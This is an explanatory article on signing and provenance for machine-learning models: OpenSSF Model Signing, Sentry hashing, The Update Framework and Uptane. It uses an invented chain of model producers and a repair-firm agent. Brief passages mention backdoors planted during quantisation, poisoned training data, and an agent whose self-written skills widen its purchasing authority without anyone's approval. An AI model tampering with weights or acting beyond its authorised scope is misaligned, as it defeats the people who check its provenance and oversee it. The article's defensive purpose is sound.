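# Signed provenance for machine-learning models and datasets, and what it can say about an agent that keeps learning

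## What a provenance record is and what is being asked of it

A provenance record for a machine-learning model or dataset describes who released it, what went into it and which steps produced it. In a signed record, whoever makes these claims adds a cryptographic signature, so that others can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them since. The idea comes from ordinary software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of specifications for protecting software on its way from author to user, defines provenance as verifiable information on where, when and how someone produced an artefact. An artefact is a file or set of files that can be copied and hashed, such as a software package, a dataset or a model.

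*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes AI systems as third-party models, datasets and software packages that automated pipelines fetch and combine. Many of these parts are hosted on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload or download a model. The publisher usually adds a model card, a page that describes the model's intended use, its test results and something of its origin. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out that readers have to trust the card, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it.

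The same paper draws a rough analogy with software. Training data corresponds to some of the components a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the finished program. Most of the tools below therefore come from software security. The analogy gets weaker after deployment, because an agent may rewrite itself, which a shipped program does not normally do.

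### How people make and alter a model

A model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It costs far less than the original training, so people who cannot afford to train a large model can still adapt one. Some kinds of fine-tuning leave the original weights unchanged and produce an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. The user either loads the adapter alongside the original weights or merges them into one new file.

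Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines 4-bit formats in which a block of weights shares a scale and each weight is stored as a small whole-number code. In the simplest case, multiplying the scale by the code approximately recovers the weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.047 is stored as the code 5 and comes back as 0.05. The quantised model behaves much like the original, but its file contains different bytes.

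### The running example

This example uses an invented model, Heron, and invented parties. Alder, a research laboratory, trains Heron 1.0 and publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Birch, a software company, fine-tunes Heron on appliance repair records, merges the resulting adapter into the weights and publishes them as Heron-Repair. Cedar, a volunteer who converts popular models for small computers, quantises Heron-Repair to 4 bits.

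Dogwood, a repair firm, downloads Cedar's file and runs it as an agent, a program in which the model picks an action, carries it out through software tools such as a calendar or a parts catalogue, reads the result and picks again. Before acting, the agent reads its memory, a store of notes from earlier jobs. Over some months it also gains skills, short procedures that it writes down after a job goes well and then reuses. One skill is ordering a pump from a second supplier when the first has none in stock. Finally, Dogwood trains the model further on the agent's job records and swaps in the new weights.

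The weights are only one part of the agent state, which is everything that shapes the agent's next action: weights, adapters, prompts, memory, skills and tool settings.

### What digests, signatures, attestations and logs establish

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a one-line note or a model of several terabytes. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. If Birch downloads Heron 1.0 from a mirror site and its digest matches the one Alder published, Birch has Alder's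 file.

Comparing digests doesn't measure how much two files differ, so a copy of Heron with one flipped bit fails in the same way as a completely different model. The comparison is also only as reliable as the source of the expected digest, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the digest printed next to it.

A digital signature deals with the second of these. Alder keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the digest of Heron 1.0, and releases the signature with the model. Birch then checks the signature against the file and Alder's public key. If the check passes, Birch has the two assurances listed in NIST's *Digital Signatures*: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance also depends on facts outside the mathematics. Someone must have tied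 the public key to the name Alder in a way Birch trusts, and Alder must have kept the private key secret. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the security of the whole system depends on that secrecy. If an attacker gains the use of the private key, which is called key compromise, the attacker's signatures pass every check that Alder's would.

A valid signature shows that a key holder signed these bytes, not that the bytes are safe. If Alder trained Heron on poisoned data, its signature on the result is still valid. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) while quantising a model can also validly sign the doctored file.

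A bare signature is also vague. SLSA's *Software attestations* compares it to a single bit of information whose meaning the signer and the checker have to agree on beforehand. It might mean "we made this", or "we tested this", or something else. An attestation is a signed statement that spells the meaning out. Here is a simplified one for Cedar's step, with invented digests:

```
subject:         heron-repair-q4    sha256: 71c0...
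predicate type:  quantisation
predicate:       input   heron-repair    sha256: e85a...
                 method  4-bit, converter version 3.2
signed by:       Cedar
```

The layout follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a common format for such statements. The subject is the artefact, and the predicate is what the signer claims about it. Software that reads the statement matches the subject by digest alone, so the statement still applies if Dogwood renames the file.

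This attestation is a transformation record because it binds the digest of a step's input to the digest of its output. Suppose Birch has also published one, with Heron 1.0 as the input and e85a... as the output. A reader can then trace Cedar's file back to Birch's and then to Alder's, and so reconstruct the model's lineage, the chain of models and datasets it descends from.

The attestation establishes only that Cedar made this claim about this file. Cedar could have entered any input digest. One remedy is re-derivation, in which someone repeats the step from the recorded inputs and compares the result with the published file. Another is to run the step in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which program it loaded. If Cedar had quantised Heron-Repair inside one, Dogwood could rely on the chip's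 maker instead of Cedar's word. Security engineers call the hardware's statement a remote attestation. It describes a machine, and SLSA warns readers not to confuse it with a signed statement about software, such as Cedar's attestation about its file.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed statements, and outsiders can detect if it is later altered. The best-known logs hold website certificates, the signed statements that tie a public key to a web domain. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling state in *RFC 9162*, the specification for those logs, that a log does not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate but lets the domain's owner find out. If an attacker stole Alder's key and signed a malicious "Heron 1.1", and users refused any release missing from the log, the attacker would have to log the forgery. Alder would then see a release it never made, but the log helps only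 if Alder is watching it. Sigstore, the signing system behind much current model signing, keeps a log of this kind.

The detection of alteration rests on a Merkle tree, a structure in which each node is a hash of the two nodes below it. Laurie and colleagues work through a log with seven entries, *d0* to *d6*. The log hashes the entries to get the leaves *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and *j*, and then hashes upwards in pairs:

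- *g* = H(*a*, *b*), *h* = H(*c*, *d*), *i* = H(*e*, *f*)
- *k* = H(*g*, *h*), *l* = H(*i*, *j*)
- root = H(*k*, *l*)

To prove that *d3* is in the log, the log's operator provides the three hashes *c*, *g* and *l*. The checker hashes *d3* to get *d*, combines *d* with *c* to get *h*, combines *h* with *g* to get *k*, and combines *k* with *l*. If the result equals the published root, *d3* is in the log. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes.

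A similar proof shows that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. When the log held four entries, its root was *k*. Someone who saved *k* can, given *l*, compute H(*k*, *l*) and compare it with today's root. If the two match, the first four entries have not changed. This doesn't rule out a dishonest operator showing one version of the log to Alder and another to Dogwood. Laurie and colleagues leave the remedy for that outside their specification and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

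### Where an ordinary file signature stops matching

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each sign the weight file they publish, and nobody signs anything else. The table shows what happens to those signatures through the six stages.

| Stage | What changes | Alder's signature, checked against the weights in use | Latest signature on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder releases Heron 1.0 | nothing yet | matches | Alder's, matches |
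| Birch fine-tunes it | weights | fails | Birch's, matches |
| Cedar quantises it | weights and file format | fails | Cedar's, matches |
| Dogwood deploys it as an agent | prompts, tools, memory | fails | Cedar's, matches |
| The agent gains skills | skill files | fails | Cedar's, matches |
| Dogwood updates the weights | weights | fails | Cedar's, fails |

Alder's signature stops matching the model when Birch first fine-tunes it, long before there is an agent. This is expected, because a signature covers exact bytes and Birch set out to change them. The usual answer is to sign again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that, since fine-tuning alters only some of a model's parameters, signers should measure and re-sign only those. Birch's new signature identifies Birch but does not connect Birch's file to Alder's. To connect them, Birch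 has to publish a transformation record.

If Birch had shipped its adapter as a separate file, Alder's signature would still match the original weights. Dogwood might then see a green tick next to Alder's name while running a model that Birch had changed considerably.

The fourth and fifth rows are a more awkward case of the same thing. Cedar's signature still matches after the agent fills its memory and learns to order pumps from a new supplier, because neither changes the weight file. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that change unevenly as they learn in the field. Their weights drift slowly, their memory of events turns over quickly, and their skill library grows in steps. The paper calls a weight hash stale after the first field update. That is true of the sixth row. When an agent's weights stay fixed, the hash remains correct but covers less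 and less of what determines the agent's behavior.

### The four questions

Someone who holds a record of this kind, and perhaps a running agent as well, can put four questions to it.

A signature shows who released a model or dataset, as long as the key belongs to the named party and nobody has stolen it. Impersonation is a practical worry. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names.

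A signature on the file does not show what went into it or how it was made. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their own signing scheme, on its own, gives the user no information about how the model was produced. That information has to come from attestations, and it is only as reliable as the reason for believing them.

A user may want to know whether a file is the version they should have now. Suppose Alder discovers that Heron 1.0 can be made to reproduce private data, withdraws it and releases a corrected version. A mirror that still offers 1.0 is offering a genuine file with a valid signature and an accurate history, but Alder no longer authorises that version. A user can learn this only from an up-to-date statement by Alder, separate from the signature on the old file.

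Dogwood's manager approved an agent in the spring and wants to know whether the one ordering pumps in the autumn is still the agent the record describes. A trusted execution environment could show which program the machine loaded, but the agent acquired its notes and skills after that. Qin and colleagues go further and hold that provenance cannot establish what a learning agent has become.

How the system behaves is a separate matter from all four questions. Alder could sign, document and keep up to date a model that gives dangerous advice about gas boilers, and every check would pass. Dogwood could run a file of unknown origin for years without a complaint. Watching the agent doesn't answer the four questions either. Qin and colleagues observe that behavioural tests catch a substituted or drifted model only if it behaves differently on those tests. Months of good conduct also cannot prove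 that an agent's authority has not widened unnoticed. Dogwood's agent may have ordered the right pump every time, but that doesn't show whether anyone at Dogwood authorised it to buy from the second supplier.

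## OpenSSF Model Signing and what it proves about a released model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for putting one signature on a whole released model, usually a folder of several files. Heron 1.0, for example, might consist of two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer file, which holds the rules for splitting text into the units the model reads. If Alder signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old configuration and every signature would still match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this objection.

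The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the method with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and released a stable version of the software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the format as a standard that other tools can implement.

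### Signing and checking a release

Alder runs the signing tool on the Heron folder. The tool hashes every file, using SHA-256 unless Alder chooses another function, and writes each file's path next to its digest. This list is the manifest. With invented digests, it looks like this:

```
config.json              sha256: 3b1f...
tokenizer.json           sha256: 9ac4...
weights-1.safetensors    sha256: 04de...
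weights-2.safetensors    sha256: c877...
```

The tool puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, the same format as Cedar's attestation. It signs the statement and places the statement and signature in an envelope. It then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a stranger needs to check the signature, such as Alder's certificate. The result is one small file, `model.sig` by default, that is distributed with the model. The tool doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any file format.

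When Birch downloads Heron, its copy of the tool first checks the signature on the manifest, which shows only that Alder's list is genuine. The tool then hashes the files in Birch's folder, builds a second manifest and compares the two, as described in *model_signing*, Sigstore's documentation for the reference software. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, an early version of the command-line tool could announce success after a failed check and return the exit code that automated systems treat as a pass. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

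The timing of signing and checking affects what they prove. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of AI and security companies, advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends. If Alder signs only at publication, an insider can alter the weights after training, and Alder then signs the altered version. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) want users to check a model's signature every time they use it, including when they upload it to a hub, deploy it or build another model from it.

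### Logins in place of long-lived keys

By default the tool signs through Sigstore, so Alder doesn't have to manage a private key. An engineer at Alder logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login provider issues a token that identifies the account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to the account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes this certificate as valid just long enough to sign one model. The tool enters the signature and the certificate in Sigstore's transparency log and stores proof of the entry in the bundle. Birch can still verify Heron years later, because the log entry's timestamp shows that Alder signed before the certificate expired.

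An automated job can also sign a model. A training pipeline on GitHub Actions gets a certificate that names its repository, workflow file and branch, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) shows. If such a job signs Heron, Birch can learn from the certificate which job signed it and whose job it was.

Birch has to tell the tool which account to expect. Anyone with a Google account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an attacker can validly sign a doctored copy of Heron under their own name. The check exposes this only if Birch has learned from a reliable source which account Alder uses.

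Sigstore also overstates its protection when it claims that logging stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. An attacker who takes over Alder's account can sign as Alder until Alder recovers the account. Sigstore itself instructs signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity, which implies that logging doesn't prevent them.

Alder could instead sign with a long-lived private key, either on its own or with a certificate that Alder issues itself or gets from a certificate authority. It can keep the key in a hardware device. Signing this way suits companies that already manage their own certificates, and it needs neither a login provider nor a public log. But a thief who copies the key can keep using it, and without a public log Alder has no list of signatures to check for forgeries.

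### Which changes the check catches

Suppose Alder signed the four files above and Birch checks a copy that someone has altered, both with default settings.

| Change to the copy | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One number in `weights-2` changes | fails | the file's digest differs |
| `config.json` disappears | fails | a listed file is missing |
| A new file, `helper.py`, appears | fails | the signed manifest has no such entry |
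| A new file appears inside the `.git` folder | passes | the tool skips files belonging to git, a version-control system |
| `weights-2` gets a new name | fails | the manifest pairs each digest with a path |
| The repository gets a new name or moves to another hub | passes | paths start at the model folder |

The rules on paths and git files come from Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. Red Hat tested the case in the second row on one of IBM's Granite models, and the tool reported a signature mismatch after the configuration file was deleted.

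The result for `helper.py` depends on the settings, because since version 1.1.0 a user can tell the tool to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the model folder, but risky if the loading software runs Python files it finds there. Signers can also exclude files. If Alder leaves out `README.md` when it signs, newer versions of the tool record the exclusion in the signature and skip that file during checking, so anyone could rewrite its safety instructions without causing a failure.

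The check doesn't use the repository's name, so Birch can download Heron from any mirror and still verify it. But a mirror can also offer Heron 1.0 as "Heron 2.0", and Alder's signature will still match.

A rival could also delete Alder's signature and sign the same files under its own name. CoSAI argues that signing protects ownership because, if a producer signs all its models, another company can't pass off its own model as that producer's. That argument doesn't cover a rival that claims Alder's model as its own. An OMS signature shows who vouched for a set of files, but the signer may not have trained the model.

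CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That immunity does not follow from anything a signature establishes. If Alder trained Heron carelessly, Alder's signature would make it easier to prove that Heron was Alder's model.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest adopter that CoSAI describes. Every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale, but its account doesn't give the number of signed models or an estimate of how many customers check the signatures.

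In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer downloads NVIDIA's signing certificate from the NGC service and uses it to check the downloaded model. A first-time customer therefore depends on NGC for both the model and the certificate. An attacker who controlled the whole service could replace both, though a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under an IBM email address. It presents the signatures partly as a way to get feedback, and asks users, before verifying a signature, to check that they haven't added, removed or changed any files.

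Hugging Face and Kaggle are harder cases because anyone can upload to them. Sigstore designed its software so that such hubs could check signatures on upload, or sign models uploaded unsigned. In April 2025 Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face as a future hope. CoSAI thinks hubs should check uploads but expects this to add little for users, who should check for themselves anyway.

Signing protects users from a malicious distributor altering a model only if they insist on a signature from the right party, although CoSAI also writes that signing completely removes this risk. A distributor can change the weights and delete `model.sig`, leaving what looks like any other unsigned model. Companies can automate the signature check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

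People who use a model through a website cannot check its signature, because they receive its answers but not its files. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the model's outputs.

### Hashing large models quickly

Checking a model before every use takes time because the tool has to read the whole model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) consider frequent checks worthwhile and mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. A company that checks models only when it downloads them would miss such tampering. But hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes an ordinary processor up to 26 seconds. Adding processors doesn't help, because each step of a common hash function needs the result of the previous one.

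The OMS software can cut large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU, the chip that runs the model and can do thousands of small calculations at once. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time, and then combines the digests in pairs until one is left, as in a transparency log's Merkle tree.

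One difficulty is that a model's layers are scattered across the GPU's memory. Copying GPT2-XL's layers into one continuous block took an extra 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. Gan and Ghodsi's better design leaves the layers in place and uses a table of their addresses. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory and was usually faster.

This design ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore's hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. The gap is smaller for SHA-256, the OMS default, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The best SHA-256 speed-up was about 30 times on the GPU used for the main tests and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. These SHA-256 figures are more useful to anyone considering Sentry as a faster way to do what OMS does now.

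Datasets need a different method, because training programs shuffle the records and often mix several providers' data. Sentry uses lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of the individual records:

LtHash(*M*₁, ..., *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + ... + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

Each *M* is a record and *h*(*M*) is its digest, treated as a row of 16-bit numbers. Sentry adds the rows position by position and drops any overflow, so *q* is 2¹⁶. Shuffling the records doesn't change the total, and Sentry can keep a separate total for each provider. To remove a record, the provider subtracts its digest and signs the new total.

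With small batches, checking the data on an ordinary processor took 41% of the data-loading time for a set of small images and 76% for a set of texts. Sentry reduced these shares to 13% and 5%. The check can't finish until the last record has loaded, so the model may already have trained on a tampered record by the time the check fails.

Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model in the tests was GPT2-XL. NVIDIA's instructions for checking signatures use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as GPT2-XL has. Sentry also hashes the weights as they sit in memory, so its digest won't match the one in an OMS manifest, and Alder would have to sign Heron a second time with Sentry. That digest doesn't cover the configuration and tokenizer files.

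### From signed files to signed lineage

Faster hashing makes a finished model quicker to check, but it doesn't show how the model was made. In their position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that an attacker may replace an open model with malware, and that a developer may train one with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. A signature on the finished model helps users detect such a replacement. To address the data risks, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers also use Sigstore to prove properties of their training datasets.

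CoSAI builds on the same idea with what it calls the claimant model. A producer signs claims about a model, and each user decides whose claims to believe. A claim may be that the model has a certain digest, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. CoSAI also describes three stages of maturity for organisations that adopt signing.

OMS today provides basic integrity, the lowest stage. Alder signs Heron as a set of opaque files, and the signature no longer matches the weights once Birch fine-tunes them.

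The next stage, signature chaining, is the strongest argument that signing can be used to track a model through later changes. Each party that changes the model signs the result and publishes a transformation record, so each change is added to the model's lineage. The records need a single digest for each version, which CoSAI suggests computing from the whole manifest.

For Heron, this would put demands on everyone after Alder:

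- Birch checks Alder's signature before fine-tuning. Afterwards it signs Heron-Repair and publishes a claim that names Heron 1.0's digest, the repair records and the training process.
- Cedar checks Birch's signature and claim, quantises the model, signs the new file and publishes a claim of its own.
- Dogwood checks the whole chain and decides whether it trusts Alder, Birch and Cedar. When it trains the model on the agent's job records it becomes a producer too, and it owes a new signature and a new claim for every update.

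One missing claim breaks the chain. If Cedar signs its file but publishes no claim, Dogwood can't fix this with its own signature, because it doesn't know what Cedar started from. CoSAI expects such gaps and advises companies to plan for partial verification, but it doesn't explain why a volunteer like Cedar would do the extra work.

A complete chain can also contain a false claim. CoSAI's remedy is for users who discover one to stop trusting whoever signed it. That might deter NVIDIA, which has a reputation to protect, but Cedar could open a new account and start again.

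The tools for chaining were still unfinished at the end of 2025. In September, CoSAI said the OMS software aimed to support signed provenance claims in future releases. Even storing the claims was awkward, because a claim added to a signed folder counts as an unlisted file and makes the check fail. In December, project contributor ralphbean (2025) proposed leaving such files out of the signature by default, so that new claims could be added over a model's life without invalidating the signature.

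In CoSAI's most advanced stage, the claims follow a fixed structure and software checks them against a company's rules. Dogwood could refuse any model whose producer had not named its training data, or whose signed test score was too low. A signed score describes the model at the time of signing, so a safety score that Birch signs for Heron-Repair does not cover the notes and skills that Dogwood's agent picks up later.

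OMS can cover some of that material, since a skill can also be a folder of files. NVIDIA already signs agent skills with OMS and recommends the strict check, which rejects unlisted files, for skills in production. That works for skills NVIDIA writes and publishes, but Dogwood's agent wrote its own procedure for ordering from a second supplier, so Dogwood would have to decide who signs it. If the agent's software signed it automatically, the signature would not amount to approval.

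## The Update Framework and stolen signing keys

A signature on Heron 1.0 stays valid after Alder withdraws the model, and software publishers have the same problem with old versions of their programs. A thief who copies a publisher's signing key could also send malicious updates to every customer. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software updates that deals with both problems. The publisher puts a few small signed files next to its releases, and a program on the user's computer, the client, checks them before it downloads anything else.

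Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) published the design in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* after examining 16 updater configurations, including those of Firefox, Ubuntu and Red Hat. They count an attack as successful if the user's computer installs, or keeps, anything other than the latest version. Leaving Birch with a genuine but withdrawn Heron 1.0 would therefore be a successful attack.

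### What updaters lacked in 2010

Where these updaters used signed files, a signature from one key was enough. None used signed files to show that its list of updates was recent. Most relied instead on an encrypted connection to the publisher's server, which gives no protection once someone breaks into the server. Four, including Ubuntu's, had no protection.

Two incidents from 2008 show how badly recovery could go. An attacker broke into the server on which Fedora, a version of Linux, signed its software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on that same server. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the attacker might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got a Red Hat system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed its hardware had kept the key safe,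 but the malicious packages had valid signatures and Red Hat had no secure way to revoke them.

Samuel and colleagues concluded that an updater must authenticate three kinds of information:

- the content of updates, because otherwise an attacker can supply malware;
- their timeliness, because otherwise an attacker can hide new releases by repeating old answers, which is a freeze attack;
- the state of the repository, meaning the set of files on offer at one moment, because otherwise an attacker can combine files that never belonged together, which is a mix-and-match attack.

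### Four roles and their files

TUF divides the work of signing among four roles. A role is a set of keys with one job, and each role signs its own file. The current specification from The Update Framework defines them as follows:

- The root role signs `root.json`, which lists the keys of every role, including its own, and the number of them that must sign.
- The targets role signs `targets.json`, which gives the path, size and digest of each file that users may install.
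- The snapshot role signs `snapshot.json`, which gives the current version number of `targets.json` and of any similar files that other people sign for parts of the repository.
- The timestamp role signs `timestamp.json`, which identifies the current snapshot. A server signs a new copy automatically every few days or hours, even if nothing else has changed.

Each of these files has a version number and an expiry date. The timestamp key has to be online because a machine uses it constantly, but the specification advises publishers to keep the other three roles' keys offline.

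Suppose Alder has replaced Heron 1.0 with Heron 1.1. Its `targets.json` might look like this, simplified and with invented values:

```
type:         targets
version:      8
expires:      2027-01-15
targets:      heron/weights-1.safetensors   4.9 GB   sha256: 5d0e...
              heron/weights-2.safetensors   4.7 GB   sha256: b316...
delegations:  filters/*   safety team's keys, 2 signatures needed
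```

Version 7 of `targets.json` gave the digests of Heron 1.0, and Alder withdrew that model by signing version 8. These version numbers track the file, not the model. If Heron 1.1 turned out to be worse, Alder could send users back to 1.0 by signing a version 9 with the old digests.

The last line is a delegation. Alder's safety team publishes a filter that screens Heron's answers, and Alder trusts the team's keys only for files in the `filters` folder. If the team signed a weight file, clients would reject it. Alder can end the delegation by signing a new `targets.json` without that line.

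Delegation lets many publishers share one repository. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, with a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. Developers could sign their own libraries but nobody else's. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB (460 KB compressed), and it changed whenever any developer released a new version.

### A client's update check, in order

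Birch fine-tuned Heron 1.0 and wants to know whether it is still the version to build on. Its client works through these steps and stops if any check fails:

1. It records the current time and uses that time for every expiry check.
2. It loads the last `root.json` it trusted. The first copy came with the client. It then looks for the next version, and the one after that, until there are no more. Each new version needs enough signatures from the previous version's root keys and enough from its own. The last one must not have expired.
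3. It downloads `timestamp.json` and checks the signature, version number and expiry date. If the version is the one it already has, nothing has changed and the check ends.
4. It downloads `snapshot.json`, which must match the version in `timestamp.json`, and the digest too if there is one. It checks the signature and expiry date. No targets file may have a lower version number than before, or have vanished from the list.
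5. It downloads `targets.json` and checks it against the snapshot in the same way. If the file Birch wants isn't there, the client searches the delegated roles in order of priority.
6. It downloads the file, up to the stated size, and compares digests. Only then does it hand the file over for installation.

A dishonest mirror can still refuse to answer, but it can't deceive the client without forging a signature.

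| Attack | What the mirror does | Field that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | offers version 7 of `targets.json` after Birch has seen version 8 | `version` |
| Freeze | keeps repeating version 7, so that Birch never sees version 8 | `expires` |
| Mix-and-match | offers Heron 1.1 with last year's filter | `meta` in `snapshot.json`, which lists the targets files' versions |

The rollback check works only if the client has an earlier version to compare against. A newly installed client has none, so only the expiry dates protect it from old files. Checking those dates relies on the computer's clock, and Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look valid.

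Expiry also creates work for honest publishers. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular timestamps by far the most controversial part of the design. If Alder's signing server breaks down for a week, every client reports a possible attack. TUF lets the updater either stop or show a warning, and users tend to ignore warnings. The post advises publishers to renew timestamps two or three times as often as necessary, and doesn't recommend them for most open-source projects, which have nobody on call. Projects that go without them give up the protection that matters most to Birch, because a withdrawn model with no expiring timestamp looks the same as a current one.

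### Why two keys out of three are safer than one

Each role has a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, independently of the others. If Alder uses one key, the role fails 5% of the time. If Alder has three keys and requires two signatures, the thief needs at least two of them:

P = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7%, or roughly a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key. By the same calculation, if Alder has a 5% chance of losing each key, it has about a 0.7% chance of being unable to sign. If it had two keys and needed both, a thief's chance would fall to 0.25%, but Alder's chance of being locked out would rise to almost 10%.

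However, the keys are probably not compromised independently. Three keys in the same safe can be stolen together, and three engineers at one company may fall for the same fraudulent email. Faulty software has also produced thousands of guessable keys. An additional 1% chance of all three keys being exposed at once raises the two-of-three scheme's failure rate to about 1.7%, more than double the earlier figure. Samuel and colleagues therefore advise publishers to store keys on separate systems under different passwords, and to generate them with different software. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store them together, making them no safer than one key.

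### Stealing each role's keys

The table shows what a thief could do with enough of a role's keys to meet that role's threshold. It follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues and assumes the thief can also answer the client's requests, for example by running a mirror.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do to Birch |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | hide new releases until another role's file expires |
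| Snapshot | nothing |
| Targets | nothing |
| Timestamp and snapshot | hide new releases for longer, and mix old files with new |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | install a malicious Heron |
| Root | all of these, by replacing every other role's keys |

The targets row makes the design look safer than it often is. Against the specification's advice, many publishers keep the snapshot key online with the timestamp key, so an attacker who breaks into the server gets both. Only the targets keys then protect against malware.

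The length of a freeze depends on the expiry dates, which Thomson Reuters (2026) publishes for its own TUF repository. On 9 June 2026, the timestamp file had seven days left and the snapshot file nine, while the root and targets files were valid until June 2027. Someone who stole only the timestamp key that day could have hidden new releases for nine days, or for almost a year if they also stole the snapshot key. The root and targets roles each needed only one signature, from the same person. TUF allows this, but it meant the repository lacked the protection of requiring several signatures.

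### How root rotation recovers from a theft

Suppose Alder has three root keys, A, B and C, with a threshold of two, and a thief copies C. Alder creates key D, writes version 5 of `root.json` listing A, B and D, and signs the file with A and B. Both keys are on the old and new lists, so the two signatures meet both thresholds. Once Birch's client has accepted version 5, it ignores signatures from C. A client that last ran under version 2 downloads versions 3, 4 and 5 in turn and ends up with the same list.

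Alder can replace a stolen targets, snapshot or timestamp key in the same way, because `root.json` lists those keys too. It then signs the affected files again with the new key. Alder uses its root keys to vouch for the replacement, whereas Fedora had to use a key that might have been stolen.

A thief might also have used the stolen keys to sign a file with a very high version number, so that clients would reject Alder's genuine files as too old. To recover from this, a client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root file replaces the keys for either role.

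Recovery works only if clients receive the new root file. A thief with the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys could block version 5, and Birch's client would then accept malicious releases until version 4 expired. This is a reason to make root files expire quickly, but Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects, partly because each renewal exposes the root keys to theft.

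If the thief copies both B and C, rotation no longer helps, because the thief can also sign a version 5. Alder would have to send users a new root file by some other route. The specification advises publishers in that position to assume that attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

### Uptane and the rules for vehicles

A modern car contains many small computers (electronic control units), and a manufacturer often needs to choose updates for each car. That requires online keys, which are easier to steal than offline ones. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes earlier systems as forcing manufacturers to choose between customised updates and resistance to stolen keys.

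Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for vehicles, uses two repositories. The Image repository lists all available software and relies on offline keys. The Director repository uses online keys to tell a particular car what to install. A unit that performs full verification checks both, so an attacker who controls only the Director can't make it install new malware. The Uptane standard assumes that an attacker may take over either repository but not both.

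Some units are too slow or have too little memory for this, and check only the Director's targets file. A thief with the Director's targets key could install malware on such a unit if they could also send messages inside the car. These units also don't read root files. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* says the units have no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. The manufacturer has to install new software that contains the new root file.

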